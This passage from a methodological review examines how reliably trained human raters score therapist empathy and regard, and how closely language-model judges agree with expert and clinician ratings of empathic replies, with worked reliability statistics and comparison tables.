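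However, a model could pass this test of consistent warmth by answering every confession with the same warm sentence, without addressing anything the person said. Wilkins counts hearing everything the client says as part of regard, so raters would also have to check whether each reply addresses the specific thing the person admitted.

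## How well trained observers of therapy sessions agree

The published reliability of observers' ratings of therapist empathy ranges from about .2 to about .9. The lowest figure comes from two raters who each listened alone to the same short recordings, and the highest come from raters who had trained together on a scale with several items. Part of the gap arises because some studies report the reliability of one rater's scores, while others report the reliability of scores averaged across raters, which is usually higher.

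### The Truax and Carkhuff scales

In 1966, Truax published results from four raters who had used the Accurate Empathy Scale on 50 segments of recorded therapy. Rennie, Burke and Toukmanian, in *Counsellor Communication Style as a Determinant of Rater-Perceived Empathy*, quote the reliability as .76 and think that it describes the average of all four raters. If so, the Spearman-Brown formula, run backwards, gives the reliability of one of them:

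$$r_1 = \frac{r_k}{k - (k-1)\,r_k} = \frac{.76}{4 - 3 \times .76} = .44$$

Rennie and colleagues at York University in Canada calculated both figures for their own study. They had recordings of volunteers talking to 64 counsellors, most of them counselling students, about a difficulty with someone important in the volunteers' lives. Four raters scored three and a half minutes of each interview for empathy on Carkhuff's five-level scale. All had learned to use the scale, or a revision of it, on earlier courses. For the study, each worked alone with a tape and a copy of the scale.

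Pairs of these raters had intraclass correlations between .19 and .50, averaging .32. The four together reached .65, as the Spearman-Brown formula predicts from .32. On Cicchetti's scheme, .65 is "good" and .32 is "poor", so a reader's opinion of these raters would depend on which figure the study reported.

Rennie and colleagues remark that their pairwise figures were low compared with most of the literature, but some of that literature is weak evidence. Tinsley and Weiss complained that researchers often left out reliability, borrowed it from other studies or had raters score the same material twice. Several of their examples are papers by Carkhuff. One from 1971 gave no reliability, one from 1969 with Cannon relied on figures that other investigators had obtained elsewhere, and three more had raters score the same material twice. Even a rater's agreement with their own earlier scores may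 look too high, because someone who hears a tape again soon afterwards may remember the first score.

### Fifty segments from five therapists

In 1970, the psychologists Chinsky and Rappaport questioned what Truax's raters had been agreeing about. Truax (1972), in *The meaning and reliability of accurate empathy ratings*, published a rejoinder, and Rappaport and Chinsky published a further paper the same year. Their case rested on a second set of ratings that Truax had collected, for the same segments with the clients' words erased. The two sets of scores correlated at .68. Unreliable scores can't correlate perfectly even when they measure exactly the same thing, and with reliabilities of .76 and .66 the expected ceiling is

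$$\sqrt{.76 \times .66} = .71$$

The observed correlation was therefore almost as high as it could be. Chinsky and Rappaport concluded that the raters were reliably rating something other than empathy as the scale defined it, such as the therapist's manner of speaking.

The reliability figure itself is also questionable because the 50 segments came from only five therapists. Rennie and colleagues point out that raters may have recognised each voice, decided early on that the therapist was good or bad, and let that opinion shape their later ratings. The scores would then be far from 50 independent judgements.

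Invented numbers show what this does to the intraclass correlation. Suppose the variance between therapists is 1.0, the variance between segments by the same therapist is 0.2, and the error variance is 0.5. Across all the segments, and then among the segments of a single therapist, the reliability is

$$\frac{1.0 + 0.2}{1.0 + 0.2 + 0.5} = .71 \qquad\qquad \frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.5} = .29$$

The raters in this example can tell the five therapists apart quite well but are poor at telling one therapist's better moments from the worse ones. Someone who read only the .71 figure might trust them to do both.

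Repeated therapists also make a coefficient less certain than it looks. For an average, statisticians estimate how many independent observations a clustered sample is worth with

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of segments per therapist and $\rho$ is the correlation between scores for the same therapist. In the example, $\rho$ is 1.0/1.7, or .59, so 50 segments in groups of ten are worth about eight independent ones. The formula doesn't carry over exactly to a reliability coefficient, but it gives an idea of the loss. An ordinary correlation of .76 has a 95% confidence interval of about .61 to .86 with 50 independent cases. With eight cases the interval is .12 to .95.

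When raters can recognise a therapist's voice, they will agree more than their judgement of empathy warrants if they all like the same voices, and less if their tastes differ. The York study avoided this problem by taking one full segment from each of 64 counsellors, and its four raters still reached a moderate joint reliability of .65. Using each counsellor only once may partly explain why this is lower than Truax's .76, but the scale, raters and counsellors also differed.

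Lambert, DeJulio and Stein published another critical review in 1978. By then, according to Elliott and colleagues, researchers had become sceptical of the broad claims made for empathy. *Observer Ratings*, an online guide to empathy measures, notes that researchers still continued to use the Truax and Carkhuff scales widely.

### The Therapist Empathy Scale

Later instruments mostly replaced the single scale of levels with several items. Watson and Prosser's Measure of Expressed Empathy has 22 items covering the therapist's voice, gestures and kinds of response, and raters score how often each occurs. *Person centred and experiential psychotherapy scale* (Freire et al., 2014) cites a Pearson correlation of .84 for that measure's inter-rater reliability. A Pearson correlation doesn't reflect differences in how severely raters score, so it would be 1.00 for any two of the judges in Tinsley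 and Weiss's Case 2.

Decker, Nich and colleagues (2013), in *Development of the Therapist Empathy Scale*, shortened this measure to nine items. Raters watch or listen to a session and score each item from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"), for a total of 9 to 63. Decker and colleagues tested the scale on 315 sessions by 91 therapists in a trial of ways to teach motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people find their own reasons for changing a habit. The ICCs were .87 to .91. It is unclear from the abstract whether these are for one rater or an average. If they are for an average of two, one rater's reliability would be .77 to .83, still far above the York figure.

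Lee, Chui and colleagues (2022), in *Formality in psychotherapy*, got similar results when they used the scale on 156 videotaped sessions in Cantonese, four from each of 39 trainee therapists in Hong Kong. Two raters scored 61 of the sessions, and the consistency ICC for their average was .90. The equivalent for a single rater is .82, which is the relevant figure for the other 95 sessions if only one person scored each. The totals had a standard deviation of 7.9 points, so the typical error in a single rater's score is about 3.4 points. A therapist who scored 39 might well have scored anything from 32 to 46 with a different rater.

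Even this may be slightly optimistic, because Lee and colleagues had eight raters and a consistency coefficient leaves out differences in how severely they rated.

The scale's success is probably due in part to its number of items. If a rater misjudges the therapist's tone of voice but gets the other eight items right, the total barely changes. But a general liking for the therapist raises all nine items together, so adding them up doesn't reduce this halo effect. Internal consistency, a measure of how closely the items rise and fall together, was .94 in Decker and colleagues' data and .96 in Hong Kong. These figures may be high because therapists who are good at one part of empathy are also good at the rest, but a strong halo effect would produce the same figures.

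### Empathy as one overall impression

Raters using the Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code, or MITI, give one global score for empathy, based on their impression of the whole recording, and separately count behaviours such as open questions and reflections. Because the global score is the only empathy item, no other items can offset an error in it.

*Rate My Therapist*, which also tests a machine's scores for the same sessions, reports an ICC of .60 between trained human raters using one version of the coding scheme, and places this within the range of earlier studies. The raters scored drug and alcohol counselling sessions on a seven-point scale. When the researchers reduced the scores to "high" and "low", kappa was .74. The high group averaged 5.9 and the low group 2.2, with little spread within either, so few sessions can have been near the dividing line, where raters would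 be most likely to disagree. The kappa therefore doesn't necessarily show that a two-point scale works better.

In *Treatment fidelity in the Camden Weight Loss (CAMWEL) intervention assessed from recordings* (Noble, Godfrey and colleagues, 2018), the same two raters scored the same sessions for empathy on two scales, which allows a more direct comparison. The sessions were 22 recorded consultations in a London weight-loss programme whose advisers included a nurse, two osteopaths and two fitness trainers. The intraclass correlation (ICC) for the two raters' average score was .79 on a seven-point item from a scale of therapeutic alliance (the working bond between helper and client) and .53 on the five-point Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity (MITI) rating.

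The raters' standard deviations suggest why. These were 1.6 and 1.3 points on the alliance item, and 0.7 and 0.6 on the MITI rating. Together with the ICCs, they imply a typical error of about 0.9 points on the alliance item and 0.5 on the MITI rating, or 14% and 13% of the distance from the bottom of the scale to the top. The differences between consultations that both raters picked up had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points on the alliance item and 0.4 on the MITI rating, or 20% and 10% of the scale. So the raters were about equally precise on both measures, but as a share of the scale, the consultations were spread twice as far apart on the alliance item.

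This is range restriction with an unusual cause. Both scales were used on the same helpers in the same consultations, so the helpers can't have been more alike on one scale than on the other. This supports Hallgren's advice to try more scale points, or different descriptions of the points, before blaming the raters.

With so few recordings, though, the difference between the scales may be due to chance. The 95% confidence intervals, .50 to .91 for the alliance item and −.14 to .80 for the MITI rating, overlap widely. They are also probably too narrow, because the 22 consultations came from just five advisers, the same number as Truax's therapists.

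Noble and colleagues call their coefficient ICC(2,2), which in Shrout and Fleiss's numbering counts it as error when one rater scores more harshly than the other. Yet they describe it as a test of consistency, which would ignore that difference. The distinction matters for the alliance item because one rater averaged 3.8 for empathy and the other 4.6. If .79 is a consistency figure, the absolute-agreement figure would be about .73.

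The two raters hardly agreed on one item of the alliance scale, the adviser's "communication style". The ICC was .07, although their average scores were close, at 4.4 and 4.6. The first rater's scores had a standard deviation of 1.3 and the second's only 0.6. The first apparently heard clear differences between the consultations and the second almost none, so the advisers' similarity can't fully explain the low ICC.

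Raters agreed more closely on counts of behaviours than on most overall impressions, but the difference was smaller when counting required interpretation. The ICC was .83 for simple reflections, which stay close to what the client said, and .63 for complex reflections, which add meaning. To count complex reflections, raters have to decide whether the helper added meaning or only repeated what the client said, the same decision that separates a 3 from a 4 on Carkhuff's scale. Complex reflections were also rare, at fewer than one per consultation, and rarity alone makes an ICC unstable.

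The table makes the empathy figures comparable. Its last column comes from the Spearman-Brown formula, except for the York study, which reported .32 directly. The last row comes from *Empathy, Challenge, and Psychophysiological Activation in Therapist–Client Interaction*, in which two untrained university students gave their first impressions of how empathic five therapists seemed when rephrasing what a client had said.

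| Scale and material | Raters averaged | Reliability of the average | Reliability of one rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate Empathy Scale, 50 segments from 5 therapists | 4 | .76 | .44 |
| Carkhuff's scale, 64 counsellors | 4 | .65 | .32 |
| Therapist Empathy Scale, 61 sessions in Hong Kong | 2 | .90 | .82 |
| Alliance scale, empathy item, 22 weight-loss consultations | 2 | .79 | .65 |
| MITI global empathy, same 22 consultations | 2 | .53 | .36 |
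| First impressions, short segments from 5 therapists | 2 | .58 | .41 |

The last column gives the relevant figures for a project in which one person scores each session, and only the Therapist Empathy Scale is clearly reliable enough for that use. The untrained students agreed with each other about as well as trained raters using the MITI or Carkhuff's scale. Their material was harder to rate in some ways, because they saw only a short stretch of talk before each rephrasing and the therapists' psychodynamic approach limited displays of emotion.

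### Warmth and positive regard

There is far less evidence on regard. The closest measure in the CAMWEL study is warmth, for which the average of the two raters' scores had an ICC of .81 (interval .54 to .92). A single rater's ICC would be about .68. Agreement on warmth was as good as on empathy, but both results come from the same 22 consultations and five advisers.

Warmth is also only part of what Rogers meant. In Barrett-Lennard's terms it belongs to the level of regard, and raters can give a high score without knowing whether the adviser would have stayed warm if the participant had admitted to eating takeaways for three weeks. Noble and colleagues' separate checklist of what the advisers were supposed to do originally included an item closer to acceptance, "advisor shows acceptance of the participant", but they removed it because raters couldn't judge it reliably from sound alone. An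 adviser may show acceptance by a look or a nod. A broader item about being positive and non-judgemental stayed on the list.

Noble and colleagues also observe that raters can code a behaviour more reliably when it is present, because they can go back to the recording and discuss whether it meets the definition. Unconditional regard is harder to code reliably because much of the evidence for it is that the helper did not judge, which leaves raters no specific moment to replay and discuss.

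Some empathy scores also include ratings of regard. Sharp (2016), in *Towards Elucidating the Operationalization and Measurement of Empathy in Clinical Outcome Research*, lists empathy scales with items that measure something else. One item on the Therapist Empathy Scale rates warmth, which it describes as including seeming "kindly disposed toward or fond of the client". The scale's high reliability is therefore partly reliability in rating regard, but a single total can't show how much. Sharp argues that impressive reliability figures have often distracted researchers from the content of the items.

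### How researchers train raters

Training begins with a manual that defines each item and describes its scale points. For their checklist, Noble and colleagues also gave raters a crib sheet with examples of what would count. The raters then practise on recordings from outside the study. In Hong Kong, eight raters practised on eight sessions from the same clinic. The CAMWEL raters scored 10 practice consultations on the alliance scale and 18 on the MITI, then discussed where their scores differed. Raters learn from such discussions, for example, that one of them takes a cheerful tone as warmth while another hears it as brushing the client off.

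Next, the trainees compare their scores with those of someone more experienced, because two trainees may agree while making the same mistake. In the CAMWEL study, one researcher scored six consultations on the MITI and another scored three on the alliance scale. Each then met the raters to go over the differences in their scores.

Many teams let raters start on the real material only after they reach a set level of reliability. This works only if the team knows which coefficient it is using. The eight Hong Kong raters had an ICC of .79 on their practice sessions. That is a strong result if it describes a single rater, but if it describes the average of all eight raters' scores, a single rater's reliability would be only .32. The later single-rater figure of .82 makes the first reading more likely, though the raters may have improved by then.

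During the study itself, raters work independently and without information that could sway them. The raters in *Rate My Therapist* did not know who the counsellor was or when in the trial a session took place. The CAMWEL raters did not know which clients had lost weight. A rater who knew that a client had lost ten kilos might easily judge the adviser to be more understanding.

Raters' standards can shift over weeks of work, a problem called drift. A rater who has heard thirty dull sessions may start giving a 5 to one they would have given a 4 at the beginning. A second person can catch this by scoring some recordings from every stage of the study. The CAMWEL raters guarded against drift by meeting to discuss discrepancies after every five consultations.

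Two raters who meet regularly and keep adjusting to each other can drift together, so that their agreement stays high while the meaning of a 4 gradually changes. Mixing an early recording in with new ones and comparing its new scores with the old ones would reveal this. Rating the same material twice is the obvious way to detect a shift in one rater's standards, although it is a poor test of agreement between raters.

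*Development of a Scale for Assessing Basic Psychotherapeutic Skills* gives the cost of established observer scales, and the extensive training they require, as reasons for designing a simpler one.

### What training changes

The studies give only indirect evidence that agreement rises with practice. The York raters had all taken courses in the scale but never practised together, and one rater's reliability was .32. The Hong Kong raters practised together and reached .82, but they also used a different scale and rated whole sessions on video, so training can't explain all of the difference.

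Studies of other therapist skills give a slightly better idea of the range of results. In *Assessing mentalization in practice* (2025), three raters scored 22 sessions of a therapy that helps people make sense of their own and others' states of mind. The absolute-agreement ICC for one rater ranged from .95 for the total score down to .64 for the therapist's "not-knowing stance", the weakest of six areas of skill. This stance is an attitude of curiosity about what the client thinks, and it may be the closest of the six to empathy. Lay counsellors in Goa, India, who rated recordings of their peers' sessions, agreed much less. *Improving the scalability of psychological treatments in developing countries* reports ICCs of about .61 for their treatment-specific skills, but these are for the average of three raters, and the figure for one rater is about .34.

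The CAMWEL study suggests that practice alone does not explain how well raters agree. Its raters practised on almost twice as many consultations for the MITI as for the alliance scale, but agreed less about empathy on the MITI. The empathy code may have needed more practice because it was harder to rate.

None of these studies measured the same raters before and after training or randomly assigned raters to different amounts of training, so it is hard to separate the effect of training from the effects of a better scale, fuller recordings or a more varied set of therapists.

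*Testing the Treatment Integrity of the Managing Cancer and Living Meaningfully*, a study of therapy for people with advanced cancer, reports a pilot in which raters scored 26 recordings. Of the 15 items that had passed a first check, only one had a good ICC, ten were moderate and four were poor. Because reliability was too low, the team changed the procedure. Raters still scored each session independently, but then compared their scores item by item, replayed the recording where they differed and agreed on a score. Discussion can correct a slip, such as a missed sentence, but it can also lead raters to adopt the more confident rater's score. The agreed score doesn't show which happened, and its reliability remains unknown unless a second pair of raters separately goes through the same process.

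### Agreement within one team

No rating scale covers every case, so the raters on a team discuss unclear cases and settle them as they come up. They might decide that "I hear you" counts as a weak reflection, or that a therapist who interrupts can never score above a 4. The raters then agree more, partly because they have learned their team's rules, but another team with the same manual may have settled the same cases differently.

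Ordinary reliability figures can't show this. The eight Hong Kong raters had all practised on the same eight sessions, but the ICC used a two-way random effects model, which treats raters as a random sample from a wider population. Their .90 is good evidence of how well two other members of that group would agree, but much weaker evidence about two raters in another city. Rennie and colleagues did draw raters at random from two lists, one for each training background, and the two groups gave average ratings of 1.67 and 2.35 on the five-level scale.

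The objection is less serious when one team scores everyone. A researcher who wants to know which of 39 trainees is the most empathic can rely on one team, because its private rules apply to every trainee equally, though those rules may still favour one style of therapy over another. A researcher who compares the trainees' average with a published norm, or with scores from another clinic, needs both sets of raters to follow the same rules. The most direct check would be for two teams to train separately from the same manual, score the same recordings and report the agreement between teams as well as within them. If the teams disagreed, the recordings they scored differently would show which decisions the manual had left out.

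## How well language-model judges agree with people

Software was scoring therapists' empathy before large language models existed. In *Rate My Therapist* (2015), a speech recogniser transcribed 200 drug and alcohol counselling sessions, and a statistical model predicted each session's empathy score from the words. The predictions correlated at .65 with the human scores. The trained raters' agreement with one another (ICC) was only .60, so if each score came from one rater, even a perfect judge could have correlated with the scores at no more than √.60, or .77. The same software also sorted the same counsellors' sessions into high and low empathy, an easier task on which its F1 score was .86 and the raters' kappa was .74.

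Studies of language-model judges report their results in just as many forms, which is one reason they seem to contradict each other.

### Replies written by people

The most detailed favourable evidence comes from an article by Kumar and colleagues in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (February 2026). According to their university's announcement, *Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable for judging empathic communications* (2026), models came close to experts and did much better than everyday people.

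The 200 conversations came in equal parts from four collections, each with its own rubric. Empathetic Dialogues has three questions, only one of them about empathy. EPITOME has its three scales. Perceived Empathy has nine questions, most of them about how far a reply would make the other person feel, for example, understood, accepted or cared for. Lend an Ear has six questions about particular behaviours, such as giving unsolicited advice. Three experts and a model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered all 21 questions. For each of three collections, Kumar and colleagues drew ten conversations from the quarter that crowdworkers had scored highest, ten from the lowest quarter and thirty from the middle, so that the replies would vary in quality. This guards against range restriction.

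The median weighted kappa was .58 between pairs of experts and .60 between the model and the experts' median score. Kappa varied across individual questions by far more than the .02 difference between these figures. In the table, the experts' column gives the middle value of the three pairs.

| Question | Between experts | Model and experts | Crowd and experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging elaboration (Lend an Ear) | .69 | .86 | .43 |
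| Explorations (EPITOME) | .76 | .76 | .51 |
| Practical advice (Perceived Empathy) | .77 | .74 | .34 |
| Emotional reactions (EPITOME) | .53 | .64 | .70 |
| Validating emotions (Lend an Ear) | .39 | .63 | .32 |
| Interpretations (EPITOME) | .29 | .59 | .37 |
| Feeling accepted (Perceived Empathy) | .57 | .45 | .18 |
| Empathy, single question (Empathetic Dialogues) | .53 | .35 | .15 |
| Dismissing emotions (Lend an Ear) | .49 | .17 | .12 |

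Experts and the model both did well on questions about behaviour that is easy to see in the text, such as asking a question or giving advice. The more the experts agreed with each other on a question, the more they tended to agree with the model, with a correlation of .67 across the 21 questions. Kumar and colleagues conclude that models are generally reliable where experts are.

Dismissing emotions is the main exception. On the same 50 Lend an Ear conversations, the model's kappa was .86 for encouragement but .17 for dismissal. Two other models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached .11 and .14 on dismissal. Dismissive replies may have been uncommon in the sample, which would lower kappa, but experts rating the same conversations still reached .49. Of the questions in the study, this is probably the one that matters most to a developer who wants to catch bad replies before release. Dismissal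 is also hard to judge from single words, because a supporter can dismiss someone's trouble in a friendly tone.

The single empathy question, about whether the replies showed an understanding of the person's feelings, is another exception. It is the closest to the instruction a developer would write without much thought. Across the full Empathetic Dialogues rubric, which also covers fluency and relevance, crowdworkers agreed with the experts slightly more than the model did (average kappa of .35 against .28).

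The study's question about feeling accepted comes closest to measuring positive regard. On that question, the model's kappa of .45 is lower than the experts' .57, but with only 50 conversations the difference could easily be due to chance. If kappa behaves roughly like a correlation, the 95% interval around .45 runs from about .20 to .65. The experts also barely distinguished acceptance from the rest of the rubric. For eight of the nine Perceived Empathy questions, the variance inflation factor was above 10, so an expert's answers to the other questions predicted more than 90% of the variation in each. A judge that agreed with the experts about acceptance may therefore only have shared their general impression of the reply.

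### Is .60 as good as .58?

The two headline figures are not quite comparable. The .58 compares one expert with another. The .60 compares the model with the median of three experts, in which each expert's peculiarities partly cancel out. A fourth expert, no better than the other three, would also have agreed with that median more closely than .58. If we treat kappa as a correlation and the median as an average, the expected figure is

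$$\frac{r_1}{\sqrt{r_1 + \frac{1 - r_1}{3}}} = \frac{.58}{\sqrt{.58 + .14}} = .68$$

It would be slightly lower for a true median. By this standard, the model comes near a fourth expert but does not match one.

Agreement also depends on the model. A supplementary table compares three models, and the medians of its 21 figures are .53 for Gemini, .52 for Claude and .40 for GPT-4o. Gemini's figure may be lower here than in the main results because the supplement compares the model with one expert at a time, which would produce a gap of about this size. If so, .53 is the right figure to compare with .58.

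The preprint gives crowdworkers' median agreement with the experts as .33 in its results and .20 in its discussion, and the item-by-item figures support .33. Either way, crowdworkers agreed with the experts much less than the model did, partly because they gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. The model's averages usually fell between the two.

One supporter, writing to someone lonely, asked, "Anyone in your life you could reach out to?" All three experts rated this a weak exploration because it was superficial and passed the work of support back to the lonely person and their acquaintances, but the crowdworker gave it the highest score. EPITOME's crowdworkers had up to an hour of training with feedback, so unfamiliarity with the rubric can't fully explain the difference. In 48% of the Lend an Ear replies that the experts found dismissive, at least one crowdworker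 saw validation or understanding, a kind of disagreement that never occurred between two experts.

### Whose standards the model had learned

The three experts co-wrote the study. Two are senior professors of communication, and the third had trained with one of them. The experts had only a brief overview of each rubric and little joint practice, so Kumar and colleagues regard their agreement as a lower bound on what structured training could achieve. They cite trained coders who reached a Krippendorff's alpha of .73 with another scheme for supportive messages. Experts with that much practice would have been harder for a model to match.

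The model had help from its prompt, which included a guide to empathic communication and three scored examples. The guide came from the same research team and recommends validating feelings before solving problems, asking open questions, and getting permission before giving advice. The examples came from the same collection as the conversation to be judged. This is a sensible way to build a judge, and a developer could copy it, but the .60 measures how well a model can apply these experts' standards after seeing how they score. Experts who tolerate more advice, or who value challenge more, might agree with the model less.

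All the helpers in the study were also human. The Perceived Empathy collection originally included replies from an AI system, but Kumar and colleagues removed them. Human helpers write clumsy, hurried and self-absorbed replies as well as good ones, and such large differences in quality are easy to rank.

In *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments*, Chen, Swartz and colleagues (2026) also tested a judge on human helpers, this time in transcripts of real therapy. GPT-4o-mini scored therapists' utterances on the three EPITOME scales and for reflection, and scored longer segments for rapport. The human raters were university students who were majoring in psychology or had taken at least two psychology or counselling courses, and all attended training workshops. Three students scored 50 utterances for each part of empathy, and six scored 200 segments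 for rapport. Chen and colleagues report the ICC for averaged scores, so the last column gives the reliability of one student, calculated with the Spearman-Brown formula.

| Quality | Between students, averaged | Model and students | One student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions | .63 | .60 | .37 |
| Interpretations | .76 | .75 | .52 |
| Explorations | .83 | .73 | .61 |
| Reflection | .65 | .66 | .39 |
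| Rapport | .72 | .81 | .30 |

Chen and colleagues call these results good to excellent, which is accurate for averages. The figures for the model are also averages. If each was calculated with the model and the students' mean score as the two raters, the single-rater values for the four parts of empathy are between .43 and .60. The students' mean over six raters is much steadier than any one student's ratings, which makes the model's lead on rapport less surprising. Rapport here covers mutual liking, confidence, appreciation and trust, so it overlaps with regard but also includes the client's side of the relationship.

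Two of Chen and colleagues' choices probably raised the agreement figures. They sampled so that the different score levels were well represented, which gives more variety than ordinary therapy talk would. They also revised their prompts by checking them against annotated data. If the final test used the same data, the reported agreement is somewhat too high.

Their comparison of models addresses the objection that the judges used in this literature are out of date. They gave identical prompts to GPT-4o-mini and five other models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Overall ICCs, which also cover what the clients said, ranged only from .71 to .80, although the models' costs differed about tenfold. The choice of model mattered more for rating clients' emotions, where the average ICC ranged from .61 to .74. A newer judge alone seems unlikely to change the results much for the therapist's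 side.

### Replies written by models

Developers mostly want to score chatbots, whose replies are more alike than people's. In the study by Badawi and colleagues, language models wrote nine of the ten replies to each message and a person wrote the other. Four model judges and a group of clinically trained raters scored the same replies. The judges ranked the sources of the replies for empathy in much the same order as the clinically trained raters, but gave far higher scores.

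| Judge | Consistency ICC (95% interval) | Absolute-agreement ICC | Average excess over clinicians, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | .91 (.43 to .96) | .47 | 0.64 |
| o4-mini | .88 (.48 to .95) | .50 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | .84 (.40 to .92) | .38 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o | .84 (.33 to .89) | .29 | 0.82 |

On the five-point scale, the clinicians' average empathy scores for the nine models ranged from 3.62 to 4.60. GPT-4o's scores were typically higher than the clinicians' by almost as much as this 0.98-point gap between the weakest and best models. With GPT-4o as the judge, nearly everything would have passed a release threshold that a clinician had set at 4.

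A constant excess is easy to subtract, but the wide intervals are harder to fix. To get each ICC, Badawi and colleagues averaged each source's scores over the 1,000 conversations and then compared nine averages, leaving out replies from the judge's own family of models. Averaging removes nearly all the noise of individual replies, but nine points are too few to estimate an ICC precisely. The empathy results are consistent with a judge that ranks models very well and with one that ranks them rather badly. For guidance and informativeness, the ICCs were similar or higher, from .85 to .95, and the intervals were mostly narrower.

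The mean squared difference between judge and clinician, which Badawi and colleagues report separately, better describes how well a judge scores a single reply than these figures do. For Claude on empathy, it is 1.18. Claude's constant excess accounts for 0.41 (0.64²) of that, leaving 0.77, whose square root is 0.88. So even if a developer corrected Claude's leniency perfectly, its score for a typical reply would still be nearly a whole point away from the clinician's. The same calculation gives between 0.85 and 0.90 for the other three judges.

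Some of that distance must come from disagreement among the clinicians, but the main results include no figure for how well they agreed. Three clinicians took part, but the reported total of 80 to 170 hours is about what one person would need to read each conversation once, so each conversation may have had only one rater. Without a human benchmark, nobody can tell whether 0.88 is a poor result or about as good as this rubric allows.

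The rubric also separated the meanings that Ruth and Ivan disagreed over. It defined empathy as warmth, validation and concern, and rated accurate reflection of the user's experience on a separate scale called understanding. The judges' scores for understanding exceeded the clinicians' by 0.03 to 0.40 points, a smaller gap than for empathy. But the clinicians already gave understanding about 4.5 on average, which left room for the judges to score only half a point higher, so the smaller gap may not mean that models overrate warmth in particular.

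### When every reply gets full marks

*EmplifAI* (She, Pereira and colleagues, 2026) had several models each write 100 Japanese dialogues between patients with chronic illnesses and their supporters. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the dialogues from 1 to 5 on seven qualities, and three crowdworkers scored each dialogue on the same qualities. Gemini gave everything the top score, so its scores did not distinguish better dialogues from worse ones.

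| Model that wrote the dialogues | Judge's average for general empathy | Crowdworkers' average | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-o3-pro | 5.00 | 4.03 | none computable |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 32B | 4.25 | 4.04 | .72 |
| LLM-jp 13B, further trained | 2.47 | 3.27 | .61 |
| Swallow 8B, further trained | 2.30 | 3.16 | .46 |

The judge gave all 100 of GPT-o3-pro's dialogues a 5, so its scores had no variation and a correlation could not be calculated. On content comprehension the judge's average was 4.97, so at most three dialogues scored below 5, and the correlation with the crowdworkers was −.04. Range restriction usually arises because the rated items are similar, but here it arose because the judge gave nearly all of them the same score.

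The judge also exaggerated the differences between models. It rated GPT-o3-pro three-quarters of a point above DeepSeek, while the crowdworkers saw no difference and slightly preferred DeepSeek for harmlessness and the sense of security it gave.

She and her colleagues read the dialogues with the largest disagreements and asked Gemini to explain its scores. Gemini's explanations focused on politeness, correct information and constructive advice, whereas the crowdworkers wanted the supporter to acknowledge the patient's distress before trying to fix anything. In one dialogue, GPT-o3-pro pointed out the patient's mistake and added that it was not too late to correct it. This is true and encouraging, but it may put pressure on someone already struggling. A model's explanation of its own score may not reflect how it reached that score, so this account of the judge's priorities is tentative.

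She and colleagues suspect that Gemini could not judge GPT-o3-pro well because it was the weaker model. That is possible, though people can often judge writing they could not have produced. A rubric whose top level is too easy to reach would produce the same ceiling in the scores. The crowdworkers are also an imperfect standard, since crowdworkers in Kumar and colleagues' data scored generously and inconsistently, but those in She and colleagues' study used more of the scale than Gemini did. The correlations for the weaker models may also be partly due to obviously broken dialogues, because She and colleagues automatically gave the lowest score to any that ignored the required format.

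### Why 80% agreement is less than it sounds

One way to avoid the ceiling is to show the judge two replies and ask which is better. *HEART* (2026) did this with 300 emotional-support dialogues. People and 16 language models each wrote the next reply, and raters chose the better of two replies without knowing who had written them. The human raters had no rubric, while the model judges had one with five dimensions. Over 1,125 comparisons, the model judges agreed with the human raters 78.7% of the time, and the human raters agreed with each other 79.5% of the time. Several of the paper's authors work at Hippocratic AI, whose model ranked second, so the ranking calls for more caution than the agreement figures do.

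Two raters who tossed coins would agree on half the pairs, so if each side of the pair wins equally often,

$$\kappa = \frac{.787 - .50}{1 - .50} = .57$$

This is close to what Kumar and colleagues found, so the two studies support each other more than the figures 80% and .60 suggest. On pairs where the five human raters had no clear consensus and the judges' verdicts were mixed, agreement between models and people fell to 61.3%, a kappa of about .23. In these cases the models tended to prefer warm sentences that would fit any conversation, such as "I'm really sorry you're feeling this way. That sounds really tough."

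*HEART* counts people and models as agreeing when the majority of the human raters and the majority of the judges make the same choice. A majority is steadier than one person, so the models should be compared with how often another person would match the human majority, rather than with how often two people agree, which is 79.5% of the time. If every pair of replies were equally difficult, that rate would mean each person picks the better reply with probability .88, and a sixth person would match the majority of five about 87% of the time. If instead some pairs were obvious to everyone and people chose at random on the rest, the sixth person would match the majority only 79.5% of the time. The truth is presumably in between, so the models are level with an additional human rater at best and about eight percentage points behind at worst.

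The judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed with each other on 85.9% of pairs, more often than they agreed with people. They seem to share some tendencies that the human raters don't have, so a developer who gets the same verdict from all three has weaker evidence than three independent judges would provide.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured how much the correction for chance matters across 21 judges and about 541,000 judgements. On MT-Bench, a general test of chatbot answers, kappa was 33 to 41 percentage points lower than plain agreement for every judge. The size of the drop follows from the definition of kappa. With observed agreement $P_o$ and chance agreement $P_e$,

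$$P_o - \kappa = \frac{P_e\,(1 - P_o)}{1 - P_e}$$

When chance agreement is one half, the drop from raw agreement to kappa equals the rate of disagreement. A judge with 65% agreement has a kappa of .30, a drop of 35 points. The drop is larger when one answer is much more common than the other, because chance then produces more agreement.

The same arithmetic applies to clinicians. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI reported that clinicians who graded replies to people in serious distress agreed 71 to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. If half of the replies were desirable, kappa is .42 to .54. If four in five were, chance agreement rises to .68 and kappa falls to between .09 and .28. The clinicians judged desirability, not empathy, but their agreement is still a useful benchmark for language-model judges. A model that agreed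 with one of these clinicians 75% of the time would do about as well as another clinician, but both might still be poor at telling good replies from bad ones.

Norman and colleagues also found that judges' rankings moved by as many as 14 places from one benchmark to another. Two judges in commercial use gave nearly identical results when they repeated the test (reliability above .95), but had a strong bias related to answer order. None of these benchmarks concerns emotional support. The warning about percentages still applies there because it is mathematical, but the rankings probably don't carry over, since they already change between general benchmarks.

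F1 can flatter a judge even more. It combines precision, the share of the judge's positive verdicts that are right, with recall, the share of true positives that it finds:

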